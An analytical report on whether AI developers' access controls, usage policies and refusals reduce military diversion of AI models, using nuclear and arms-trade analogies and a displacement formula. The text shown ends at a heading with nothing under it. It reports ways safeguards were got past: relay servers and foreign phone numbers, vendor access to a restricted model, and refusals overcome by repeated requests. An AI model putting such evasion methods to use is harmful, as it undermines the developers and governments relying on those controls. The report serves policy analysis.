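# Can AI safety research reduce the military use of AI? How to judge access controls, usage policies and monitoring

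## How general-purpose AI reaches armed forces, and what counts as diversion

Developers train general-purpose AI models on very large amounts of text, images and code, and customers use them for thousands of unrelated tasks. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok are the best-known American examples. The same model can draft a school newsletter, summarise intercepted messages or look for weak points in a power company's network, and armed forces have become large customers. Developers commonly limit military use to some degree by checking who opens an account, writing rules about permitted uses, training models to refuse certain requests and looking for breaches. Some of these measures grew out of AI safety research, which aims to make AI less harmful. Some people hope this research will keep AI out of military use, or at least out of the worst military uses.

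### What armed forces do with the models

Much of the military use of general-purpose AI is office work. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gives staff access to commercial models. By July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users, out of more than three million eligible people (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The platform offered Gemini from the start, and on 31 August 2026 officials added ChatGPT and Grok, cleared for sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon expects its version of ChatGPT to help with planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person close to OpenAI's work gave Vincent the example of filling out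 travel forms.

Other uses are closer to combat. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), named intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among Claude's military tasks. Free Press Journal's *We cannot in good conscience accede to their request* adds operational planning and cyber operations from the same statement. Vision models, by contrast, pick out objects in imagery and other sensor data. The CDAO, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, gives this as the purpose of its Maven Smart System.

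Maven now includes language models too. In June 2026 the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, swore in a court statement that Grok was in use within Maven, and that Maven had enabled US forces to use over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran. The news agency AFP saw the filing and reported it in *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, published by Space War. Stanley credited the pace to Maven as a whole, so the figure does not show how much a language model contributed. The government also had a reason to stress Grok's usefulness, because it was using the statement to defend the power supply of an xAI data centre against an environmental lawsuit.

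Official plans go further. In a January strategy memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven projects. One is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain runs from finding a target to striking it). Another is to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth wants soldiers to have new models within 30 days of public release, and judges that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". These orders and ambitions are weak evidence of what units actually do, but they show why it is hard to restrict only "military use". A clerk and a targeting cell may use much the same model, with different data and software around it.

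### From research paper to military user

A capability often starts as a method in a research paper. Before publication, the researchers and their employer can withhold it, and a state can sometimes classify it. After publication, no one can control the idea, because anyone with the skill and the computers can repeat the work.

Training produces a model's weights, the long list of numbers that determines how it responds. Weights are expensive to produce, but copying them costs almost nothing. A developer generally has the most control while it holds the only copy, when it can keep the model in-house, sell access to it or publish the weights. If it publishes them, any army can download the resulting open-weight model, alter it and run it on its own machines. The developer cannot recall the model and will usually not know who has it.

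When a developer sells access to a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that it or a cloud company controls, and customers send requests over a network. Most means of control depend on this arrangement, because the host can verify customers, keep logs, change the model or close an account. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) takes the customer's side and treats these controls as threats to a state's command of its own forces. A supplier can build in refusals, alter behaviour through an update, withdraw the service, and leave the army unable to reconstruct why a request failed. The paper is a conceptual argument and tests nothing, but its list of controls is sound. Its remedy is to make every supplier's model replaceable. Hegseth ordered something similar when he told programme managers to buy systems whose components they can swap "at commercial velocity".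 Threatening to withdraw a model gives a supplier less influence when the model is easier to replace.

Armed forces often buy AI through intermediaries. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cleared contractors and system integrators, the companies that build another firm's model into a working military system, fill this role. Anthropic made Claude available this way in late 2024, on a platform cleared up to "secret" and run by the data-analysis contractor Palantir, according to Scientific American. BGR's *Anthropic Rejected The Pentagon's Surveillance Push* describes a later arrangement in which Claude ran in Amazon's Top Secret cloud and Pentagon personnel used it through Palantir's interfaces, including Maven.

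How much the developer can still see or do at that point is disputed. In April 2026 Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it had no visibility into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them and no "kill switch", as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The claim helped Anthropic's case, since it was answering the charge that it meddled in military operations. If the claim is accurate, a model inside a classified cloud is technically hosted, but its developer can influence its use only through the contract and the training it gave the model before delivery. In the last step, the military user chooses what data to enter and what action to take on the answer.

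### Two older meanings of diversion

The word "diversion" comes from nuclear safeguards and the arms trade, and neither field has an agreed definition. *IAEA safeguards* (Carlson, 2022) traces the nuclear history. In 1961 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, defined diversion as a state's use of supplied materials, facilities or equipment "so as to further any military purpose", or in breach of another agreed condition. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is narrower. It covers diversion from peaceful uses to nuclear weapons, so a state may still fuel a submarine's reactor if it first informs the agency and makes an arrangement with it.

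Two of Carlson's points apply to AI. First, he argues that diversion means use for a forbidden purpose, and that nobody has to show that material physically left a plant. Copying software leaves the original in place, so there may be no loss to discover. Second, the standard safeguards agreement also covers diversion "for purposes unknown". Inspectors are unlikely ever to find a bomb, so the agency can act on evidence that makes diversion more likely than not. A developer investigating a suspicious account has the same problem of proof.

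Goods in the arms trade are military from the start, so the issue is who ends up with them and how they are used. The preamble in the UK government's *Arms Trade Treaty* (2015) refers to diversion to the illicit market "or for unauthorized end use and end users". Domit, Stohl and colleagues (2025), in *The Arms Trade Treaty*, take end use to mean an item's ultimate application and end user to mean its ultimate recipient. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, describes diversion as a movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use. A working definition for ammunition from the United Nations (2020) includes administrative as well as physical movement.

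Arms exporters rely heavily on certificates in which the buyer states who will use the weapons and for what. Domit and colleagues describe how these fail: some buyers forge them, some exporters never verify them, importing states break their promises while nobody monitors, and occasionally a senior official signs a genuine certificate for arms bound for an embargoed group. A customer who ticks a box accepting an AI company's terms makes much the same kind of promise, usually with less documentation.

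Military diversion of AI means using a capability for military purposes when its developer, or the state with authority over it, did not intend or does not permit that use. The focus on use comes from the nuclear field, and the focus on permission comes from the arms trade. Unlike the definitions in those fields, this one gives a company's refusal the same weight as a state's.

"Dual-use" is a separate idea from diversion, and it has two meanings. In export control it describes goods with both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool or a satellite image. In biology, and in much writing on AI safety, it describes anything that can do either good or harm. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump later revoked, used "dual-use foundation model" in roughly the second sense, for models that might, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or escape human control. An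 army's translation software is dual-use in the export-control sense but may harm nobody, while a tool for defrauding pensioners is harmful but not military. Only the export-control sense is relevant to diversion, and almost every capable general-purpose model is dual-use in that sense, so calling a model dual-use doesn't show whether it has been diverted.

### Four test cases

A developer's own government may use a model under contract, as when a supply officer plans deliveries with ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. This is not diversion, even if one objects to military use, because the company sold the model to the government for this purpose.

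Suppose instead that the contract rules out fully autonomous weapons and the same government builds one with the model anyway. This is diversion even though the state permits the use, because under the definition the developer's refusal is enough. Someone from the arms trade might well object that a manufacturer has no veto over how a sovereign buyer uses its purchase. The Pentagon shares this view. Hegseth's memorandum calls for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and for an any-lawful-use clause in AI contracts, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows. (Anthropic's refusal of such terms led to its public dispute with the Pentagon.) Once a developer has signed such a clause, almost no lawful use can breach the contract, so recorded diversion may fall while military use grows.

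The clearest case of diversion is a foreign army using a hosted model against its terms, perhaps through a front company. In arms-trade terms, the army is an unauthorised end user. Evidence is hard to get because the front company looks like any other customer.

The definition of diversion is hardest to apply to open-weight models. If the licence forbids military use, an army that downloads the model is diverting it. If the licence allows everything, the developer has given permission, and whether military use is diversion depends on what the developer intended, which outsiders can only infer from what it said at release. Nationality also produces odd results. When China's People's Liberation Army runs models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the Chinese state is very unlikely to object, however unwelcome the use is to the US government. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* points out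 that Chinese open-weight models are equally available to contractors inside US defence supply chains, and that this use could be diversion if Beijing forbade it. The workable definition counts a use as diversion only if a developer or state has excluded it in writing. Much military downloading is then military use but not diversion, and anyone who wants to reduce it needs another term for it.

States have often put nothing in writing, because much AI law leaves defence out. The clearest example is the European Union's AI Act. Article 2(3), in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 2*, exempts systems that any public or private body sells or uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 24* says this is because the EU treaties reserve national security to the member states and public international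 law governs defence policy. The exemption applies only "in so far" as the use is military, so the Act still covers the civilian uses of a general-purpose model that an army also uses. But an article on Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional law, warns that national security is hard to distinguish from ordinary public security in practice. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, concludes that a European developer that refuses a military use "has only its contract to stand on".

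### What should be prevented?

A military use of AI counts as diversion if it was not permitted. Whether the use is harmful is a separate dispute, and older fields had a similar one. The 1961 nuclear definition covered every military purpose, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty singled out nuclear weapons. In the arms trade, the concern is as much about who receives the weapons as about how they are used.

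Some people want to prevent all military use. In 2018, Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, the programme behind today's Maven system. They argued that Google should stay out of the business of war, and Google let the contract lapse. Supporters of this view can argue that even help with paperwork frees people and money for fighting, and that a force which depends on a model for logistics will be tempted to try it for targeting. Critics reply that abstaining also gives up defensive uses and leaves the work to less scrupulous suppliers. Interviews with commercial AI firms in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) suggest that the view has limited support among companies. No interviewee called the ethics of military AI an absolute deal-breaker, and most said their own firm would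 accept any use the Pentagon required, though one feared that a firm would lose its civilian market if its AI were put to lethal use.

Others would prevent only certain uses. Amodei has held to two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans, and otherwise backs national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Some of the firms in the interview study would not build anything with "a uniquely military capability", while several thought that human control could make the more dangerous applications acceptable. This disagreement over which uses to prevent weakens the position. The Pentagon rejects any limit beyond the law. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that it must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained way".

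A third view is that developers should prevent adversaries from using their models. It also favors supplying one's own side, and OpenAI argued in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) for giving its tools to the people who defend the country. Amodei shares much of this view. He writes of the need to defeat autocratic adversaries, and Anthropic says it gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue by cutting off companies with links to the Chinese Communist Party. One problem is that what the view recommends depends on the developer's country, so a developer in Shanghai who held it would try to keep models away from the Pentagon. Another is that it sets no limit on what one's own side does with the models.

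The same control earns different marks from each position, even if it works exactly as its designers hoped.

| Control, working perfectly | To prevent all military use | To prevent certain uses | To prevent adversaries' use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer blocks a rival state's army from its hosted model | Partial gain; home forces carry on | Gain only if the rival wanted the model for those uses | Success |
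| Contract bars the home army from fully autonomous weapons | Small gain; every other use continues | Success, if that use is on the list | No gain, and perhaps a cost to defence |
| Model refuses targeting requests from everyone | Partial gain; planning and paperwork continue | Success, or excessive if human-supervised targeting is acceptable | Gain against rivals, loss at home |

If a developer had closed a thousand accounts belonging to a rival's army during the months when GenAI.mil grew from zero to almost 1.7 million users, someone worried about adversaries would consider that a good result. An opponent of all military use would consider it negligible compared with GenAI.mil's growth. Someone concerned about autonomous weapons could not yet judge it, because neither number shows what anybody did with the model.

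## Setting up the test: what to compare, what to count and what evidence to trust

When a developer closes a foreign army's account, the officer who used it can open another, switch to a competitor's model or download an open-weight one. The number of closed accounts is therefore a poor measure of how much military use the developer has prevented. To judge whether a safety research agenda (a programme of safety research and practice) reduces diversion, an assessor has to work out whose use should fall, what those users would do without the control, how to measure the difference the control makes, and how much of that difference disappears when users switch to other models.

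### Naming the user, the use and the alternative

The question "Does this agenda reduce diversion?" covers too many users and uses to be answered as it stands. An identity check may keep a foreign navy off a hosted model, but it does not stop a domestic army from breaking a contract's ban on autonomous weapons. We can answer a narrower question, such as how much identity checks will reduce the use of one developer's hosted models by China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) for cyber operations over the next year.

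The assessor then needs a baseline, a description of what would happen without the control. Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, use such a comparison to judge open-weight models. They assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the framework's six steps: specifying the threat, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, giving evidence of the marginal risk, considering how hard that risk is to defend against, and stating the uncertainties and assumptions.

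The same steps can be applied in reverse to a control, by asking what it takes away from a user who has other options. People often skip this comparison. Kapoor and Bommasani found too little research to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

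Last year's level of use is a bad baseline because military demand for AI is growing quickly, as the rise of GenAI.mil shows. Total use could rise even while a control works well. It could also fall for reasons unrelated to the control, such as a budget cut.

### Choosing a measure

A control can prevent a use altogether, delay it, force the user onto a worse model, or make the work more expensive. Measures of these effects can move in opposite directions, as the trade restrictions on Russia show. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a coalition led by the European Union, the United States, Britain and Japan restricted exports of goods that Russia's arms industry needs, and Russia turned to China for many of them. Fortune (2025) reports that between 2021 and 2024 the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76%, while the quantity fell by 13%. The average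 price had therefore about doubled, and anyone who looked only at the value would wrongly conclude that China had more than filled the gap.

With AI, a blocked user may end up paying less. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared closed and open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, and an army that runs a model on its own secure machines will have other costs. Still, a user who loses access to Claude and switches to GLM-5.2 may save money while using a model that is a few months behind.

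An opponent of all military use needs to see use prevented, while someone worried about adversaries may settle for delay or a worse model.

### Subtracting displacement

Displacement is the switch of a blocked user to another model or supplier, as when the Pentagon replaced Claude with other companies' models. It cancels part of a control's effect, and sometimes nearly all of it. One can estimate what remains by treating each way of obtaining AI as a separate route, such as accounts on hosted models, supply through a contractor, or downloads. For each route:

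*net reduction = share of military use on that route × share the control covers × share of attempts it stops × (1 − share recovered through substitutes)*

The total reduction is the sum of the reductions across all routes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an army's AI use runs through hosted models, and that a control covers 80% of that use and stops 60% of the attempts it covers. The control at first blocks 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 24%, of the army's AI use. If the army recovers 90% of the blocked use through substitutes, the lasting reduction is a tenth of 24%, or 2.4%. This is also the total reduction if the control doesn't affect the other routes.

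| Invented case | Use on the route | Covered | Stopped | Recovered | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50% | 80% | 60% | 90% | 2.4% |
| The control stops every attempt | 50% | 80% | 100% | 90% | 4.0% |
| Substitutes are slightly scarcer | 50% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 4.8% |
| No substitutes exist | 50% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 24% |

Improving the control achieves little when substitutes are plentiful. In this example, making the filter flawless does less good than lowering recovery from 90% to 80%. Developers tend to report how often a filter works because they can measure it, but the share recovered through substitutes usually matters more, and no single developer can observe it.

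An attempt should mean everything a user does to get a task done, including retries. If a model refuses 60% of requests and each try is independent, a user who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, it met occasional refusals and got past them by repeating the request a few times.

The formula also gives a travel form and a target list the same weight. An assessor who cares about particular uses should apply it to each one separately, because the inputs differ. Almost any model can fill in a travel form, so the army will recover nearly all of that use. There may be far fewer substitutes for a model that can help with a difficult cyber operation.

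### Delay as a separate benefit

The formula measures only the lasting reduction, so it leaves out the time a user spends without a substitute, which can also be valuable. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. About five months after the announcement, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with similarly strong abilities. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its restriction was worthwhile, and a count of vulnerabilities does not measure how many attacks the head start prevented. But the restriction, though temporary, did give defenders those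 months to find vulnerabilities.

The lag between closed and open-weight models is a rough guide to how long a restriction of this kind can matter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the lag was 93 days. It had been 64 days when Kimi's weights came out a month earlier, and it grows daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so an army that refuses to run Chinese models faces almost twice the wait.

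In cybersecurity the lag is longer. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the scores behind this estimate in *The Epoch Brief*, but warn that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). In the summer, AISI estimated that earlier open-weight models were four months behind on narrow tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks.

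If substitutes in the invented example all become available after three months, the control blocks 24% of the army's use for those three months and 2.4% for the other nine, an average of 7.8% over the year. With a seven-month lag, the average is 15%. In both cases, most of the first year's benefit comes from the delay before substitutes arrive. A developer can repeat that benefit by restricting each new model in turn, as long as its models stay ahead of the substitutes.

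The army often doesn't need the newest model, though these calculations assume it does. If last year's open-weight model can translate intercepted messages well enough, the army has a substitute from the first day and the delay is zero. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that adversaries can also get weaponizable capabilities from task-specific systems, built with specialised data and widely available hardware. A system that spots ships in radar images, for example, may not depend on a frontier language model at all. A lag measured on general-purpose models doesn't estimate the delay for such uses.

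In other cases the benchmark lag probably understates the real one. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts it at roughly four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and military work is more like a private test because its data are secret and its tasks unusual. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* shows similar variation, from an overall average of four months in May 2026 to about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

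Armies also need time to turn a model into a working system. An army that takes a year to build the surrounding software can start with an older model and swap in a better one when it appears, so a three-month restriction may not delay it. The same restriction would immediately affect an army that could field new models within 30 days, as Hegseth wants. We cannot tell from laboratory scores how much a restriction would delay an army. AISI's simulated networks, for instance, have no active defenders, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions beyond cyber.

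### What a sound comparison looks like

No published study appears to measure how much any control on AI, such as an access rule, usage policy, refusal or monitoring system, reduces military use. Economists have measured the effects of export controls, and their methods show what a study of AI controls would need.

Korhonen and Simola (2024), in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*, examined technology exports to Russia from 26 countries that imposed sanctions and 14 that did not. Russia had stopped publishing detailed trade figures, so they used the exporters' records. In 2021 each group sold Russia about $2.4 billion a month of the goods that the sanctions later covered. By 2023 the sanctioning countries' monthly sales had fallen to $0.3 billion and the other countries' had risen to $3.2 billion. Russia had therefore lost $2.1 billion a month from the first group and recovered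 $0.8 billion, or about 38%, from the second. The sanctioning countries had supplied half of the trade, the controls covered all of that half, 87.5% of it stopped, and 62% of the loss was not replaced. Multiplying these shares gives the 27% fall in total sales that Korhonen and Simola report.

That figure doesn't prove that the controls caused the fall. Many Western companies left Russia anyway, and the sanctioning countries' sales of unrestricted technology also halved, from $0.8 billion to $0.4 billion a month. If sales of restricted goods would have halved too, to $1.2 billion, even without the controls, then the controls explain only $0.9 billion of the $2.1 billion loss. Economists call this comparison a difference-in-differences. Korhonen and Simola made it product by product, adjusting for the season and for conditions in each exporting country. They concluded that the sanctions had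 been effective but that alternative suppliers had partly offset them. The comparison understates the effect if sanctions also scare companies away from permitted trade, since sales of unrestricted goods then fall partly because of the sanctions.

Even with good customs data, researchers disagree about whether export controls reduced Russia's imports of the targeted goods. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) followed the 50 types of goods that Russia's arms industry needs most. The total value of these imports fell by more than half for an extended period, while China's share rose from 25–30% to 75–85%. The French economics institute CEPII found that imports of targeted goods had increased, and concluded that the restrictions had not prevented Russia from sourcing them. The two groups may disagree partly because they counted different goods. Even Risinger and Hilgenstock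 found that Russia had imported more computer-controlled machine tools. The war also raised Russia's demand, as CEPII points out, so imports that held steady could still be well below what Russia would have bought without controls.

Prices can show an effect that import values can hide. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that Russia paid more for sanctioned goods even when they came from countries that had imposed no sanctions. According to The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025), Chinese exporters of controlled goods charged Russia on average 87% more in 2024 than in 2021, while similar Chinese products became only 9% dearer in other countries. Risinger and Hilgenstock are more cautious. They found that Russia paid China a premium of around 300%, but that its premium across all suppliers was below 50% for most of the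 war, and that the result depends heavily on the treatment of outliers and mixes of goods.

AI is harder to study than ball bearings, and controls on it are probably easier to escape. Russia has to replace every bearing, and each shipment may leave a customs record, whereas an army needs to download a model only once. The 38% recovery in Russia's technology imports is therefore more likely to underestimate the recovery for AI than to overestimate it.

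The closest study of AI itself concerns civilian scientists. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in China, Russia and several other countries, and *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) tested whether researchers there used it less. The team used ChatGPT to polish thousands of scientific abstracts written before its release, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals by features such as frequent use of the word "delve". They then ran the classifier on new preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. By August 2023 it flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries where ChatGPT was allowed.

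Chinese scientists might have wanted ChatGPT more than scientists elsewhere did, in which case the block could have reduced their use from an even higher level. To check, Bao and colleagues compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, since demand should be similar among them. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, they found no significant difference in use between blocked and unblocked countries. Over the whole period to March 2024, use was about two percentage points higher where OpenAI had blocked it. They attribute the block's failure to a trade that quickly developed in accounts, foreign phone numbers and relay servers.

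This is good evidence that the early block did little to reduce scientists' use of AI for writing, but weaker evidence about armies. More than 80% of the preprints from blocked countries came from China, so the study is largely about one country. The classifier infers use from wording, and in the later months it could have detected text written with other models. At the time, OpenAI's checks relied on phone numbers and internet addresses, and the company tightened them in July 2024. A soldier who needs official approval and a secure network may also find a grey-market account less useful than a scientist does.

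A similar study of military use would need counts of that use before and after a control took effect, a comparable group that the control did not affect, and figures for what armies used instead. Developers could supply some of this data. For example, they could introduce a new identity check in some countries earlier than in others and publish the change in suspected military accounts. But no one can count what armies do with downloaded models, so the figures for substitutes would still be missing.

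### Ranking the evidence

Without such studies, an assessor has to work from sources that each cover part of the formula. Contracts and court records deserve the most trust as evidence of what armed forces do with AI, followed by procurement notices, developers' misuse reports, laboratory tests and press reports based on unnamed sources. The order can change for a particular document. Laboratory tests rank low here, but they are the best evidence of how often a control works.

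Contracts bind the people who sign them, and courts can punish false statements. But a contract records what a customer may do, which can differ from what the customer does, and the most sensitive contracts are secret. Court filings exist only where there is a dispute, and each side chooses facts that help its case, as with the Pentagon's statement about Grok and Anthropic's statement about its deployed models.

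Procurement notices come directly from the military buyer, usually before anyone has a reason to argue about them. The largest public study of them, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests show what units wanted, but some may never have become working systems. Most had small budgets and deadlines of a few months, which suggests they were experiments. Classified purchases are missing, and the PLA wrote many of the public notices to attract companies that had never worked with it. The study does not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks. The documents are no longer online, and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders can't easily check its reading. McFaul and Bresnick, two of the same researchers, write in *The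 National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use of American chips from such notices. Likewise, a notice that names an AI model is good evidence of interest in it but doesn't show how many soldiers use it.

Developers' misuse reports draw on records of what users asked a hosted model to do, which outsiders do not have. But each developer sees only its own service and publishes only the cases it detects and chooses to disclose. A rise in reported cases can therefore mean more misuse, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. Skilled military users are the least likely to appear because they can hide who they are. The reports also end when the developer closes the account, so they do not cover any later displacement to other systems.

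Laboratory tests are the easiest evidence to repeat. Researchers can try the same requests on two models and measure how often each refuses, or how far each gets through a simulated attack. From this they can estimate the share of attempts a control stops, and sometimes how much quality a user would lose by switching models. They can't use these tests to estimate how much military use goes through a given access route, or whether a real unit would switch. Testers may also be less skilled or less patient than a state's specialists, so a control that passes their tests may still fail in practice.

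Press reports from unnamed sources are sometimes the only way to learn about a classified operation. Experienced reporters check what these sources tell them, but readers can't. An official may exaggerate a model's part in an operation to promote a programme, or play it down to avoid a scandal, and may not know which part of a large system produced the result. Several articles can also repeat one original claim. A report from unnamed sources becomes much stronger when a contract, a filing or a named official later confirms it. Until then, no number in the formula should rest on it.

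## Judging access control: who can reach the model

Access control is the first safeguard on a hosted model, because a user who never reaches the model cannot break its usage policy or get around its refusals. Developers mainly restrict access by blocking whole regions, checking who their customers are and who owns them, reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted organisations, and guarding the weights against theft. The first three methods depend on recognising military users, who can often pass for somebody else.

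### Regional blocks and ownership checks

A developer enforces a regional block by comparing a customer's internet address, phone number and payment details with a list of supported countries, and turning away anyone who seems to be elsewhere. This stops an officer who tries to open an account from a base in a blocked country, but not one who uses a foreign phone number and a relay server, as many Chinese scientists did to reach ChatGPT. It also misses a company from a blocked country that opens an office in a supported one. By September 2025 Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated abroad, according to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*.

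Anthropic responded with an ownership check. Its rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a region where Anthropic does not sell, wherever the organisation operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in such regions. A Singapore start-up that belongs to a Shanghai firm therefore loses access, although it would pass an address check. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, so a subsidiary's work may end up serving the armed forces whatever its managers want. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the aim was to curb Beijing's military and intelligence use of AI.

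The rule is written broadly. It covers a firm with three Chinese corporate owners that hold 20% each, because together they own 60%. A 40% stake may also count if it gives the owner control. But ownership is hard to prove, because a developer mostly has to rely on what customers disclose, and a company register may list a trust or an employee instead of the real owner. The rule blocks openly Chinese-owned branches abroad, including any that supply the PLA, but not a front company with a false ownership record. It does not affect the armed forces of supported countries, and Anthropic did not intend it to.

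### Vetted access to dangerous capabilities

Regional and ownership rules let anyone use a model unless the developer has a reason to exclude them, whereas vetted access requires the developer to approve users first. Anthropic chose vetted access for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in June the company admitted about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, on condition that each first met its security requirements.

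A PLA cyber unit would almost certainly fail such a check if it applied under its own name. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted "Mythos" AI Model* relays a New York Times report that Anthropic immediately refused when a representative of a Chinese think tank asked for access to Mythos.

The vetting did not keep out the developer's own government. The National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Pentagon that intercepts foreign communications, is using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*. Anthropic placed about half a dozen engineers at the agency to adapt the model, though it is unclear whether they take part in live operations. This evidence is second-hand, but it fits an earlier Axios article, *Trump officials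 negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), in which unnamed sources described talks about using Mythos in the federal government while the Pentagon was trying to blacklist Anthropic. If the reports are right, the NSA's use is probably not diversion, because Anthropic is helping with it, but an opponent of all military use would still count it as a failure of access control.

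Vetting an organisation also doesn't establish who can get in through its suppliers. On the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos, a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model through an outside vendor's systems, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg. The group used it regularly for the next two weeks, though apparently not for cybersecurity. Anthropic has since revoked the access and reports no other problem of this kind, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. If members of an online forum could get in on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might have done so too, and it would not have revealed its access to a journalist, as the group did by sharing screenshots.

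A government can impose a stricter test than the developer's. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. It apparently had no quick way to sort customers by nationality. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported motives, along with a warning from Amazon that its researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks out of Fable 5.

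The government's limits also affected military users at home, as parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By 27 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026).

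Vetting gets harder as a programme grows. Anthropic could examine 200 organisations one at a time, but it wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need such capabilities for defence. In October it opened a programme with three tiers of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work. With more applicants, Anthropic has to depend more on routine checks, which a front company is more likely to pass than an individual examination.

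The benefit is also temporary. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, but the open-weight GLM-5.3 came out after about three months. A military unit that Anthropic had denied access could then download GLM-5.3 without identifying itself to anyone.

### Guarding the weights

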